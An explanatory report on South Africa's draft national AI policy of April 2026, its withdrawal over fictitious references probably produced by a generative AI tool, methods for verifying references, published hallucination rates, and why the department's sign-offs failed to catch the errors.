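# South Africa's Withdrawn AI Policy: Why the Fictitious References Were Missed and Why the Redraft Slipped to March 2027

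## What the draft policy proposed and how such a policy is made

South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a draft national policy on artificial intelligence (AI) on 10 April 2026 and gave the public two months to comment. Sixteen days later the minister, Solly Malatsi, announced that he was withdrawing it, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The draft's reference list included works that do not exist, which a generative AI tool had probably invented. In September, Malatsi said he had pressed the department hard on the draft from its first version, but his office had not examined the bibliography, as Schutters (2026) reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* for the Daily Maverick. He said he had assumed that honest officials would not rely on AI without declaring it, a remark that also appears in iAfrica's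 *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. He added that the replacement should reach Cabinet by the end of the financial year, 31 March 2027. In May the department had told Parliament to expect that step by November 2026, TechCentral reported.

The department writes national policy on telecommunications, broadcasting and digital technology. Its officials answer to a director-general, who answers to Malatsi, the minister since July 2024. Only Cabinet, which consists of the President, the Deputy President and the ministers, can adopt a national policy, and it decides collectively.

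### Policy and law

A national policy in South Africa states what the executive intends to do. Section 85(2) of the Constitution lists developing national policy and preparing legislation as separate tasks of the President and Cabinet, in paragraphs (b) and (d). Malatsi published the withdrawn draft, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), under paragraph (b). A policy takes effect when Cabinet approves it, whereas a law needs a bill, a vote in both houses of Parliament and the President's signature, after which the courts can enforce it against anybody. The law firm Bowmans told clients in *South Africa* (2026) that the draft was not binding law but did indicate how government was thinking.

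The distinction is easy to miss because the department wrote much of the draft in the language of a statute. Under the draft, accountability "is mandatory", every AI system needs a gender and human rights impact assessment, and foreign suppliers must meet local standards. Cabinet approval alone would not have made any of this binding on companies. The department described the policy as a foundation for later regulations and "potentially" for legislation. Parliament has since begun to consider legislation separately. In November 2026, its communications committee heard a researcher's proposal for a dedicated AI Act, according to iAfrica's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*. The withdrawal in April therefore left the country without a plan but did not remove any legal protection.

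### The route, and how far the draft got

A policy starts as a departmental draft, often after a shorter paper of principles. Work on AI began in 2020, according to iAfrica's *South Africa to Finalize National AI Policy by 2027*, and in August 2024 the department issued a National AI Policy Framework, on which it received 32 submissions. The withdrawn draft's reference list has 67 entries, and 28 of them are such submissions, from Microsoft, Huawei, the banking and insurance associations, the state electricity company Eskom and the City of Cape Town, among others. The department also mentions desk research, comparison with other countries, consultations with academics, industry and civil society, and a working group on sectors such as health and finance. It does not name the group's members or anyone else who wrote the text.

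The second step is a socio-economic impact assessment. The drafting department sets out the problem, the options, and who would benefit or pay under each. A unit in the Department of Planning, Monitoring and Evaluation signs off the assessment before the draft goes to Cabinet. In its one-paragraph history of the AI policy, the drafting department says it followed the government's National Policy Development Framework of 2020 but does not mention an impact assessment. This omission is weak evidence of whether one was done, because assessments are submitted with the Cabinet papers and need not be included in a Gazette notice. Still, members of the public who opened the draft in April found no estimate of what the proposals would cost or whom they would affect.

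Other departments then review the text. South African ministries work in clusters, so that a minister whose field a policy affects can object before it reaches the full Cabinet. In late February 2026, Alfred Mmoto, a deputy director-general in the department, told Parliament's communications committee that the ministers of the economic cluster would review the draft in March. It would then go to a Cabinet committee and be published in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal, by the end of that month. *South Africa's draft AI policy headed to cabinet* (Musgrave, 2026) reported the same plan on 25 February. MPs could ask questions about the policy, but they do not vote on such policies.

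Cabinet decides twice on a policy, and the first decision only permits publication for comment. For the withdrawn draft, the Gazette notice gives the date of that decision as 25 March 2026, together with a special sitting on 1 April. The Minister in the Presidency, Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, announced the decision on 2 April, as Bowmans noted a week later. Malatsi signed the notice on 9 April, and it appeared the next day, with comments due by 16:00 on 10 June.

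Tyronne McCrindle wrote twice to the minister on behalf of an organisation called Article One to ask for more than the sixty days allowed for comment. As he recounts in *AI Policy Debacle Shows Dangers of Technology Used Without Public Oversight*, his reasons included the technical difficulty of the document and the lack of background information on AI's impact, which is roughly what a published impact assessment would have supplied. Malatsi announced the draft's withdrawal on the sixteenth day of the comment period, and the formal notice followed in the Gazette of 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

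If the draft had not been withdrawn, the department would have consolidated the comments, revised the text and gone back to Cabinet for final approval. Jeanette Morwane, the official who manages the project, described these steps in October when she spoke about the redraft, but gave no date for final approval, according to iAfrica's *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*. In *South Africa publishes draft national artificial intelligence policy for public comment* (2026), the law firm Fasken expected a finished policy by the end of the 2026/27 financial year. Cabinet's first decision on the redraft is now due by that same deadline, March 2027, a year after the withdrawn draft was at this stage.

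### What the 86 pages proposed

The department called the draft a work in progress and said it had deliberately left some wording open so that industry and specialists could help settle definitions. That is a reasonable way to consult, but it makes the draft hard to summarise, because it mixes firm proposals with options and, in places, with opposing positions. In the passage on computing infrastructure, for example, the department recommends foreign cloud providers and then records "a contrary view" that relying on them would put sensitive South African data at risk.

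The draft policy groups its proposals under six pillars, which the department divides into 14 "building blocks". Reports from before publication give other totals. Mmoto spoke of 14 pillars in February, evidently meaning the blocks, and Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026) lists five, omitting inclusive growth and job creation.

The first pillar, capacity and talent, covered AI teaching from primary school to university, retraining in sectors such as mining and finance, national data centres, supercomputers and wider internet access. The second, inclusive growth and job creation, included research centres, tax breaks, an AI Innovation Fund, supervised trials for small firms, and legal exemptions that would let government buy directly from start-ups. The third, responsible governance, covered security, privacy and a code of conduct for AI professionals.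 The fourth, ethical and inclusive AI, dealt mostly with bias, through diverse training data, frequent testing and independent certification of high-stakes systems. The fifth, cultural preservation and international integration, combined translation between the 12 official languages with alignment to African Union, OECD and UNESCO standards. Under the last, human-centred deployment, people would have to oversee critical AI decisions, "especially in Generative AI", a rule the department did not meet in its own drafting.

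#### Oversight by degree of risk

The draft policy would set stricter rules for AI systems that could do more harm. The department took some of this approach from the European Union's AI Act, which bans certain uses and places heavy duties on others that it classes as high-risk. The draft's four risk levels are unacceptable, high, medium and low. Its examples of high-risk uses include credit scoring, law enforcement, healthcare, and control of water systems or energy grids. An organisation running a high-risk system would have to explain the system's outputs well enough for the person affected to contest them, name an official responsible for the system, and allow audits of it. People affected by an automated decision would receive a plain-language notice. The draft presents licensing of high-risk systems only as an option.

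The draft had no test for telling one risk level from the next. A bank could guess that its credit-scoring model counted as high-risk because the department used that example, but a company selling software that ranks job applicants could not have worked out its level from the text. The department left the test to later regulations, so the grading consisted only of a principle and some examples, and nobody could yet have applied it.

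#### Three yearly phases

The timetable runs by financial year:

- **2025/26:** finalise the policy, publish draft rules for unacceptable risks and start work on guidelines.
- **2026/27:** publish the guidelines, bring in rules for high-risk uses, publish draft rules for the medium and low levels, adopt strategies for individual sectors, design the new institutions and secure money for them.
- **2027/28:** carry out whatever remains.

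The first of those years had ended on 31 March 2026, ten days before the draft appeared. iAfrica's *South Africa Publishes Draft AI Policy for Public Comment* describes the first phase as complete, treating a finished draft as all it required. But the Gazette's wording is "Finalisation of the National AI Policy", and that had not happened, because comments had not opened and Cabinet's second decision was perhaps a year away. Most likely, the department wrote the timetable earlier and nobody updated it. The later phases would have slipped even without the withdrawal.

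#### Seven new bodies

The proposals that drew the most attention were institutional. The department listed seven bodies that the policy would establish.

| Body | Task | Legal form or funding |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Commission, or National AI Office | Coordinate and refine policy, bring interested parties together, monitor progress | Non-profit company, either under government influence or more independent with part public funding |
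| AI Ethics Board | Enforce ethical governance on bias, privacy and fairness | The same two choices |
| AI Regulatory Authority | Monitor compliance, audit systems, issue certificates | Open |
| AI Ombudsperson Office | Let people challenge AI-driven decisions and obtain redress | Open |
| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate people harmed by AI where liability is hard to establish | Copies the Road Accident Fund; source of money open |
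| National AI Safety Institute | Advance safety research and write guidelines with foreign counterparts | Open |
| Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre | Track service delivery across government | Open |

The insurance fund was the most unusual of these. It was modelled on the Road Accident Fund, a state body that pays victims of road accidents out of a levy on fuel. The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework* called the Road Accident Fund "embattled". A fuel levy is clearly linked to driving, but the department did not say what the equivalent would be for AI, or who would pay it.

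The draft policy also gave no rand figure for any of the seven bodies. The department's entire budget for 2026/27 is R2.55 billion, TechCentral reported in May. This part of the text also shows signs of haste. The entry for the commission uses the same sentence on legal form as the entry for the ethics board, so it discusses the relationship between the department and "the Board".

### One regulator or several

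Commentators disagreed about whether the proposals amounted to an AI regulator. In February, before the draft was public, Baker McKenzie wrote that government had chosen several sector regulators over a single AI regulator. iAfrica repeated that reading in its summary of the published draft. On the day the draft was published, however, McLeod (2026), in *South Africa's draft AI policy is a bureaucrat's dream*, counted seven new oversight bodies. In Mondaq's *Why You Need To Engage And Comment*, the law firm ENS took a middle position and described the new bodies as additions to the existing regulators.

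The Gazette text supports ENS's account. In section 4.6, the department proposes an AI Regulatory Authority to monitor compliance, conduct audits and issue certifications. Section 4.7 keeps existing regulators in their own fields. The Independent Communications Authority of South Africa would oversee AI in telecommunications and broadcasting, the Information Regulator would cover personal data, the Competition Commission would cover digital markets, and the financial regulators would oversee AI in finance. The department would coordinate a National AI Regulatory Forum to bring them together. The draft therefore provided for a dedicated AI regulator, though not a sole one.

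The draft is much less clear about how the new authority would have worked alongside the old ones. The authority is missing from the forum's list of members. Section 4.7 also refers to an "AI Regulatory Council", presumably the same body, and the passage on bias calls for an independent oversight body to certify high-stakes systems, a job the draft had already given the authority. A lender with a biased credit model might have faced the new authority, the ethics board, the Information Regulator and a financial regulator, with no rule for which would act first. Commentators probably disagreed partly because of this confusion and partly because Baker McKenzie was writing before the draft was published. Whether the redraft will keep these bodies is still open.

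### What a fictitious reference is

A fictitious reference is an entry in a reference list for a work that does not exist, even if the entry looks ordinary. A wrong page number or a misspelt author's name is a lesser fault, because a patient reader can still find the work.

Language models produce fictitious references because they write by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, based on patterns in the text they learned from. References follow a regular format (surname, year, title, journal, volume, pages), so a model can fill each part with something likely even if no such publication exists. Some models can search the web or a library catalogue, but an entry is reliable only if the model or a person has looked the work up.

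Malatsi thought it most plausible that AI-generated citations had gone into the draft unchecked. After hearing that one of the journals in the reference list did not exist, McCrindle read through the list and identified six entries that seemed fabricated to him.

The reference list also had little visible connection to the proposals. The draft has 24 footnotes, all in its first 21 pages, and most of them support definitions of terms such as machine learning. No footnotes support the pillars, the risk levels, the seven bodies or the department's projection that AI will add about 19.9 trillion US dollars to the world economy by 2030. Someone reviewing the draft for its substance could therefore have read every proposal without having a reason to turn to the references at the back.

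## How to check a reference list, and what was wrong with this one

### How the faults came to light

The first written warning came after McCrindle asked for a longer comment period. When the minister's office replied that it could not commit to an extension, he wrote back with the six entries he had picked out and argued that the public now needed extra time to check every source in the document. He sent the letter to Malatsi on Friday 24 April, according to MyBroadband's *I am sorry. It should not have happened. I am embarrassed* (2026), which printed all six entries.

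News24 broke the story the next day in *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026). iAfrica later wrote that McCrindle's letter had prompted the investigation. That may be right, but News24 did not mention the letter and clearly did its own checking. Its reporters reviewed all 67 references, wrote to journal editors and found a fictitious entry that McCrindle had not listed. They also asked Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, to help. He looked up three of the references and concluded that they did not exist, then checked them with an AI tool and got the same result.

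News24 asked the department for evidence that the articles existed and whether it had used AI for the text, the citations or both. The department replied that it was reviewing the list. It called the problem "minor referencing discrepancies" and said they did not affect the policy's substance. By Sunday evening Malatsi had publicly confirmed that the list contained "various fictitious sources", SAnews reported.

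### Which entries, and how many

News24 and McCrindle each counted at least six fictitious references, but their lists differ. News24 printed five examples and McCrindle's letter has six. Four entries appear in both, so the two lists together name seven.

| Entry | Supposed authors and year | Journal named | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Babatunde and Mnguni, 2023 | AI Policy Journal | No trace of the journal or the article |
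| 9 | Burman and Sewpersadh, 2022 | South African Journal of Philosophy | Managing editor: never published |
| 10 | Cavaliere, McGregor and Hersh, 2022 | AI & Society | Editor-in-chief: cannot locate it |
| 19 | Etale and Naidoo, 2021 | African Journal of Public Affairs | McCrindle's letter only |
| 22 | Fourie and Botha, 2021 | African Journal of Science, Technology, Innovation and Development | McCrindle's letter only |
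| 33 | Karr and Smith, 2023 | Journal of African Law | Not in the issue cited |
| 56 | Smith and Mahomed, 2021 | Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy | Managing editor: never published |

The evidence is stronger for some entries than for others. TechCentral reported that three editors had confirmed the articles never appeared. Two said so outright, but Karamjit Gill of *AI & Society* said only that he could not find the article. Since the entry gives a volume, an issue and page numbers, his failure to find it is strong evidence that the journal never published it. For entries 19 and 22, there is no published statement from the journals, so the only evidence is McCrindle's own search.

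Entry 5 is the only one of the seven whose journal seems to be invented. The other six attach a made-up article to a real journal. These are harder to notice because a reader who recognises the *Journal of African Law* has no obvious reason to look further.

Another fault is crediting real researchers with work they never wrote. A lecturer in cyber law argues in allAfrica's *South Africa's AI Policy Cited Fake Research, Created By AI* that the list misused the names of respected authors, but gives no example. News24 quoted editors but none of the supposed authors. The closest thing to an author check came from Dominic Griffiths, managing editor of the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, who said that nobody called Burman had ever published there. It is hard to tell from a surname and an initial which M. Smith, if any, was falsely credited.

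The Daily Maverick reported that the draft justified its treatment of high-risk AI by citing a 2024 work by Müller and Schmidt in the *European Journal of Law and Technology*. This widely read example should be dropped because no such work appears among the gazetted draft's 67 references or in its footnotes.

The six fictitious references that News24 reported make up 9% of the 67 entries in the list. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives a higher figure, stating that "at least 10%" of the references to academic sources were fictitious. That is slightly too high for News24's six as a share of the whole list, although the seven in the table do come to 10.4%. It is much too low as a share of the academic sources, because only 16 of the 67 entries name a journal and a volume number, and seven of those 16 (44%) are in the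 table. The other entries are submissions, official reports, books, web pages and the like.

The seven entries also share a format. In the list that the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies gazetted, 11 of the 67 entries have their titles in quotation marks, and all seven are among them. The other four, entries 7, 21, 27 and 52, name law firms, Human Rights Watch and the news site IT-Online, and entry 27 runs two references together. Neither News24 nor McCrindle called any of these four fictitious. But the shared format suggests that somebody pasted all 11 in from one place, so a careful checker would look at those four next.

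### Five steps for one reference

TechCentral reduced the job to three questions: whether the journal exists, whether the article exists, and whether the article supports the claim. It helps to split these into five steps, because each step misses different errors. The first uses the DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that publishers register for an article and that links to its page online.

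| Step | Faults it catches | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Open the DOI or link and compare the page with the entry | Invented codes, and real codes attached to the wrong work | Anything in an entry with no code or link |
| Search for the exact title | Invented titles, even under a real journal's name | Invented titles that other documents have copied |
| Find the volume and pages on the journal's own site | Articles the journal never published, and journals that do not exist | Invented books and reports, which have no volume to look up |
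| Compare the authors with those on the publication | Real articles credited to the wrong people | Invented articles, if the checker confirms only that such a person exists |
| Read the passage that is meant to support the claim | Real works cited for something they do not say | Invented entries that no claim in the text relies on |

None of the seven fictitious references has a DOI or web address, so opening links would not have caught them. Looking for missing identifiers would still have narrowed the search. Of the 67 entries, 43 have neither a DOI nor a web address, but 28 of those are submissions, which the department could look up in its own files. The other 15 include all seven fictitious references. They also include a standard textbook on AI, so a missing identifier alone doesn't prove that a reference is fictitious.

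A real identifier can also belong to a different document. Entry 30 lists ISO/IEC 20546:2019 as an international standard on the concepts and terminology of artificial intelligence, but that standard is about big data. A checker who confirmed the number without comparing the titles would have passed the entry.

Searching for the title takes perhaps a minute and would have cast doubt on every entry in the table. Small journals and government reports are often missing from the databases, so a failed search is a reason to look further, not proof that a reference is fictitious. A successful search counts as a match only if it finds the work itself. Sibusiso Moyo, who oversees research at Stellenbosch University, warned staff and students in a May memorandum that people who do not verify their sources pass fabricated citations on (Moyo, 2026). A title may therefore appear in another paper's reference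 list even though nobody wrote the work. Searches for the seven titles now also return news reports about the draft policy.

A journal's table of contents usually shows whether a cited article exists. News24 checked the contents for entry 33, "Digital Rights and AI Governance in Africa", which should have been on pages 95 to 108 of volume 67, issue 1, of the *Journal of African Law* and was not there. If the contents are behind a paywall, a librarian or the journal's editor can say whether the article was published, as three editors did for News24.

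Comparing authors mostly turns up clerical errors. Entry 24 cites a well-known textbook chapter on machine learning under the names "Goodfellow, I., Yoshua, B., & Aaron, C.", which treats the first names of Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville as surnames. The names need correcting, but the chapter exists and the entry links to it, so the error doesn't suggest that the reference was invented.

The last step is the slowest, and it was impossible for most of this list because only 15 of the 67 entries appear in a footnote. None of the seven does, so there was no claim to test them against. Where a test is possible, the results are mixed. One footnote cites a paper on predicting prices on Nepal's stock market to support a sentence about machine learning in healthcare, finance and digital markets. Judging by its title, the paper could support at most one of the three. Another footnote cites a 2008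 article by Sohail Inayatullah on the "futures triangle", a planning method that the department used. The reference list has a different article by him instead, from 2023, so a checker who worked only from the list would miss the 2008 one.

Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real does not replace any of these steps. TechCentral recounts a 2023 case in Manhattan in which a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court decisions it had supplied were genuine. The answer was yes, but the decisions were invented, and the judge sanctioned the lawyer and a colleague. Fourie's use of an AI tool was sounder because he had already looked for the articles himself.

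### How many entries to check

An official with little time could have checked a random sample. Suppose that six of the 67 entries are fictitious. The first entry drawn is genuine with probability 61/67. If it is, 60 genuine entries remain among 66, so the second is genuine with probability 60/66, and so on. The probability that five draws miss every fictitious entry is

61/67 × 60/66 × 59/65 × 58/64 × 57/63 = 0.616

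and the probability of finding at least one is therefore 38%. The same calculation gives the figures for larger samples. The times assume ten minutes for each reference.

| Entries checked | Chance of finding at least one fictitious entry | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 50 minutes |
| 10 | 64% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 20 | 89% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| All 67 | Certain, if each check is done properly | About 11 hours |

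Ten minutes per reference is a guess. It is more than enough for a submission in the department's own files, but far too short for a book that someone has to read. The resulting total of 11 hours is about a day and a half of work, while TechCentral thought a junior official could do the check in an afternoon, assuming software did part of it. Both estimates are small compared with the years spent preparing the 86-page national policy. Explaining why nobody in the department spent that time requires looking at its sign-offs.

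Checking a sample of references will usually expose a list with many fictitious entries, but a clean sample is weak evidence that the whole list is sound. A list with six fictitious entries would pass a check of 20 about one time in nine. If only one entry were fictitious, a check of 20 would find it 30% of the time. A sample therefore makes sense as a first check, and if it contains even one fictitious entry, the whole list should be checked. A much smaller sample would be enough to expose a list as bad as the one in a Home Affairs white paper, where News24 found more than 100 fabricated references, as iAfrica noted.

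Choosing which entries to check works much better than drawing them at random from the whole list. Checking the 15 entries that have no identifier and are not submissions would have taken two and a half hours and uncovered all seven fictitious references. Even checking five of those 15 at random would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one. This is partly hindsight, because language models can also invent DOIs, and the next fictitious list may contain many of them.

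### How often language models invent references

Nobody has said publicly which tool produced the seven entries. All are dated from 2021 to 2023, which would fit someone using an older model in 2024, when the department says it started the draft. That is a guess, but the model's age matters because the rates at which models fabricate references have changed a great deal.

Moyo's memorandum puts the rate of referencing errors by AI tools at roughly 30 to 90%, a range based partly on research from 2024. An often-cited early study by Walters and Wilder (2023) covered 42 topics and found that GPT-3.5 entirely fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 18%, according to the summary in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). OpenAI has long since replaced both models.

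Newer results depend heavily on what the model has to cite. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on medical references without letting them search the web. The fabrication rate ran from 10.2% for the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to 98.4% for the worst. Opus 4.8 answered only about half of the requests and otherwise said that it could not supply reliable details, so the rate among the answers it did give must have been nearer 20%. The study also shows why author names need a separate step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed to real papers as often as Claude Opus 4.6, but named the right authors less than half as often.

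The results look far better in *NitiBench+*, a test from November 2026 that put questions about Thai law to 33 models and counted how often they cited a law or section that does not exist. Working from memory alone, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Small models did much worse, and two from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family accounted for most of the citations to laws that do not exist.

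The two results are compatible. The best models in the Thai test are newer, and a country's statutes are a limited set of texts that people quote often, whereas there are tens of millions of journal articles, most rarely cited. A request for research on AI policy in South Africa from 2021 to 2023 is probably closer to the medical test, or harder, because little such research existed. An official who used one of the newest models today would run a lower risk than these officials did, but the Thai figures do not show that the risk has gone.

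Giving the model real sources to work from reduces the problem further. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), 11 models chose citations from a set of records, and at most 1.2% of any model's citations came from outside it. Searching the open web is less reliable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* found that systems with web access fabricated 3 to 13% of the web addresses they cited. A search tool also helps only if the model uses it. In the Thai test with a search tool, how much a model invented depended largely on whether it searched.

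Authors and reviewers in other fields miss fictitious references too. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers and about 97 million references. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 by early 2026. More than 99% of papers still had none, so a list with six or seven fictitious entries is well outside what is normal in published research.

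### What automatic checkers can do

Software can do the first pass. Most checkers look up each entry in several databases and flag any that do not match, but many genuine references do not match either. One of the large audits described in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) corrected for this by measuring how many references failed to match before language models existed and counting only the increase since then. It estimated about 147,000 invented citations across four collections of papers in 2025. This method can estimate the total across a whole literature, but an official cannot use it to check whether a particular reference is real.

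*HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that check individual references. One of them, bibtex-updater, caught 82% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the sound ones. It gave no verdict on 12 to 14% of entries. In the part of the test that breaks results down by type, it caught every invented DOI, every plausible-looking invented reference, and 88.5% of the real titles with small changes. These figures probably overstate the tool's accuracy because it was developed together with the test, as *HALLMARK* states.

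If those rates held for the South African list, the tool would flag about five of the six fictitious entries, along with three genuine ones. A person could check those eight in little more than an hour. But the rates would probably not hold, because many of the 67 entries are submissions and other documents that no scholarly database contains.

*sciwrite-lint* (2026) reports running its checker on 30 scientific papers and completing 27. A second AI model judged 379 of the warnings and found 14% correct and 60% false, with the rest undecided. Most of the false alarms concerned references without DOIs, for which the checker relied on a simple title search. The developers have since added an improved matching method, so the current version should do better. But 43 of the policy's 67 references had no identifier, so the department would have faced the same problem. It would have had to check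 the submissions against its own files first, and then check by hand whatever the software could not find.

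## Why the fictitious references passed every sign-off

Malatsi gave his fullest explanation in September, nearly five months after he withdrew the draft, when Schutters interviewed him at GovTech 2026, a government technology conference in Durban. iAfrica published his main answers. He said his office had been "very, very robust" in its feedback to the department from the first draft, which made the discovery of the fictitious references so disappointing. "We didn't interrogate the bibliography," he said, because he assumed that officials who did their work ethically and honestly would not rely on AI without declaring it.

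The lesson he drew for himself was that a minister should never relax and should check every detail down to a comma, even though this makes the job harder. He also set a standard for officials, saying that using AI for research or for developing documents is "only unethical when it's not declared".

The explanation plausibly describes how a busy office reads an 86-page document. But it treats the failure as one of honesty, and honest officials can also pass on fictitious references. Someone who did not know that language models invent sources would have seen no need to declare anything beyond help with typing. By 2026 that ignorance was a poor excuse, at least in the department responsible for AI. *South Africa's AI policy cited fake research, created by AI*, by a cyber-law lecturer, points out that lawyers in South African courts had already cited sources that do not exist. The minister's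 office could have known this too, so it had a reason to check the reference list whether or not it trusted the drafters.

### How the explanation changed between April and September

In the withdrawal statement of 26 April, published by SAnews, Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included "without proper verification". The next day he told SABC News, the public broadcaster, that he had reviewed the policy many times. "We missed this," he said, and he accepted responsibility for a "lack of robust oversight", MyBroadband reported. EWN's *Malatsi says there’ll be consequences for those responsible* reports that he also conceded on the radio station 702 that there had not been enough vigilance, whatever the internal discussions.

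The robust feedback he described in September and the lack of robust oversight he described in April can both be true if the feedback dealt only with the proposals. But in April he included his own office in the failure, while in September he described it as having done its part and then been let down.

Between those two accounts, on 26 May, he answered questions from Parliament's communications committee. *Malatsi asks to appear before Parliament* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that he had asked in April to appear once the internal investigation was complete. It was still running when he appeared. According to ITWeb, MPs complained that the presentation was brief and focused on remedies rather than on what had happened. Still, his answers in May explain more than the September interview does.

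Shaik Imraan Subrathie, an MP for the African National Congress (ANC), asked whether anyone had used AI in developing the policy and whether a human had overseen it. Malatsi replied that there had been no red flags about undeclared AI use at any stage. He said that, with hindsight, the fault in his own oversight was that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference". He added that drafts sometimes carry a disclaimer about unverified references, but the ministry had seen no such sign in this one.

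That last remark may explain a good deal. If officials normally mark unchecked references, reviewers will assume that an unmarked list has been checked. The convention depends on the person compiling the list knowing which entries to mark, so it fails when that person has copied in a batch of references and assumes they are real.

Malatsi also told the committee that the department had a systems challenge and a people challenge. People had not disclosed their use of AI, and the department had no system for catching undisclosed use. In September he mentioned only the people. His May explanation is better, because a working check would have found the fictitious references whether the drafters were dishonest, careless or mistaken.

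Malatsi's descriptions of what the drafters had used AI for also varied. In his budget speech on 12 May, he said that generative AI "was used irresponsibly during the drafting", as TechCentral reported. Two weeks later he told the committee of a "non-disclosure" about AI in the formulation of the policy and, most importantly, in the references, according to iAfrica. The admission in Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* is narrower. It covers only the compiling of the references, so a reader would conclude that people wrote the policy itself.

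### What the department has said about ChatGPT

The director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, was the only official to name a tool. She told the committee on 26 May that it had emerged in internal discussions with officials that ChatGPT "was used for the editing of the policy document". She also said the department had pinpointed where the fictitious references came from, but she did not say where. She told MPs that the department would communicate the outcome of the investigation.

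ChatGPT may well have invented the references, but these two statements do not establish that. Jordan-Dyani did not say so, and "editing" is an odd word for adding references. A request to tidy the wording would not normally produce seven new journal articles in the reference list. A request to make the whole draft more academic might, and a request for supporting sources certainly could. An official who had made any of these requests might later describe it as editing. The word may also have come from officials who were under investigation and had a reason to choose a mild one.

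Eleven entries in the reference list share a format, and somebody seems to have pasted them in together. Three of them have 2024 dates and titles about South Africa's "AI Policy Framework", which the department issued in August of that year. If all 11 were added at once, it was probably after the framework came out, while officials were turning it into the policy. They would then have had about a year and a half to check the entries before Cabinet approved the draft, so lack of time does not explain why nobody looked them up.

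The department could settle most of this from its own files. Word-processing software can record who inserted a passage and when, and ChatGPT accounts usually keep a history of conversations unless the user deletes it. The cyber-law lecturer asked for the same information about which tool was used, who used it and at what stage.

### What each layer was there to check

In the gazetted text, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies describes the policy process as "evidence-based" and mentions most of the bodies the draft passed through, but does not say what each was supposed to check. The middle column below is therefore inferred from each body's job.

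| Layer | What it was there to do | Reported statement about checking references |
|---|---|---|
| Drafters | Write the text and supply its sources | Officials mentioned ChatGPT for editing, but no check |
| Quality assurance in the department | Find errors before the text left the building | Malatsi: internal checks flagged nothing |
| Director-general's office | Answer for the department's work | None about checks before publication |
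| Minister's office | Test the substance and political direction | Malatsi: did not verify each reference |
| Planning, Monitoring and Evaluation | Sign off the impact assessment | None |
| Ministers of the economic cluster | Protect their own departments' interests | None |
| Cabinet | Decide whether to publish the proposals for comment | None |

Only the second layer was clearly responsible for references. When Malatsi withdrew the draft, he promised consequences for those responsible for "drafting and quality assurance", which implies that somebody was assigned to quality assurance. A month later he told MPs that the department had no internal system for verifying material produced with AI. Perhaps the quality assurance consisted of proofreading and formatting, or perhaps little of it was done. The ANC's study group on communications asked him to tell Parliament which officials had been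 responsible for it. In his reported answers on 26 May, he neither described the work nor named the officials.

The two signatures printed in the Gazette came too late to be very useful as checks. Omega Shelembe, then acting director-general, signed the foreword on the same day that Malatsi signed the notice, eight days after Cabinet's special sitting. By then, finding a problem would have meant going back to colleagues who had already agreed to the policy. Someone must have signed off the document before it went to Cabinet, but the Gazette does not reproduce that sign-off.

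At the higher levels of approval, nobody could reasonably be expected to look up volume 41 of the *South African Journal of Philosophy*. A minister in the economic cluster reads a draft for its effects on mining or trade, and Cabinet was deciding only whether to let the public comment. Each of these bodies could reasonably assume that the department had confirmed its own sources, and the number of approvals then made the document look better tested than it was. When Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June, the Minister in the Presidency said this would allow a rework of the policy so that it achieved its goals, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). That statement is about the next draft and doesn't explain why the first one was approved.

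Several light checks would probably have caught at least one fictitious reference. Suppose quality assurance, the director-general's office and the minister's office had each spent 50 minutes checking their own random sample of five references. Each sample would have had a 61.6% chance of missing every fictitious one, so the chance of all three missing them would have been 0.616 × 0.616 × 0.616, or 23%. That leaves a 77% chance that at least one office would have found a fictitious reference. As far as anyone has said, none of the three looked up a single entry, so the layers of sign-off added nothing.

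It would take less work to have one official close to the drafters check the whole list and sign a record of the check. Everyone above that official would then only have to ask for the record. Malatsi has instead resolved to check every comma himself. That would use up a minister's time on work a junior official can do, and it would last only as long as he stayed interested.

The department could also have turned to outside readers. The Academy of Science of South Africa had commented on the framework in 2024, and its submission is the first entry in the reference list. In its June statement on the withdrawal, the Academy called for scientific rigour, transparency and expert oversight in AI policy (ASSAf, 2026). The draft itself provides for "independent oversight and peer reviews", but only to evaluate the policy once it is in force.

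### Declaring AI use and checking what it produces

iAfrica called Malatsi's September rule "a usable standard". It is easy to remember and does not ban a tool that officials will use anyway. The trouble is the word "only". Imagine that the department had printed a sentence on the first page saying that it had used ChatGPT to edit the policy. By the minister's rule the officials would have acted ethically. The seven fictitious references would still have been in the list, and a student who relied on one of them would have been just as misled.

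Conversely, an official who uses AI to find sources, opens every one and reads the relevant passages, but does not disclose the tool, has broken the rule. The public may have a fair complaint about openness, but nobody has received a false reference. Disclosing AI use lets readers know how a document was produced, but someone still has to check that its sources exist and support what it says.

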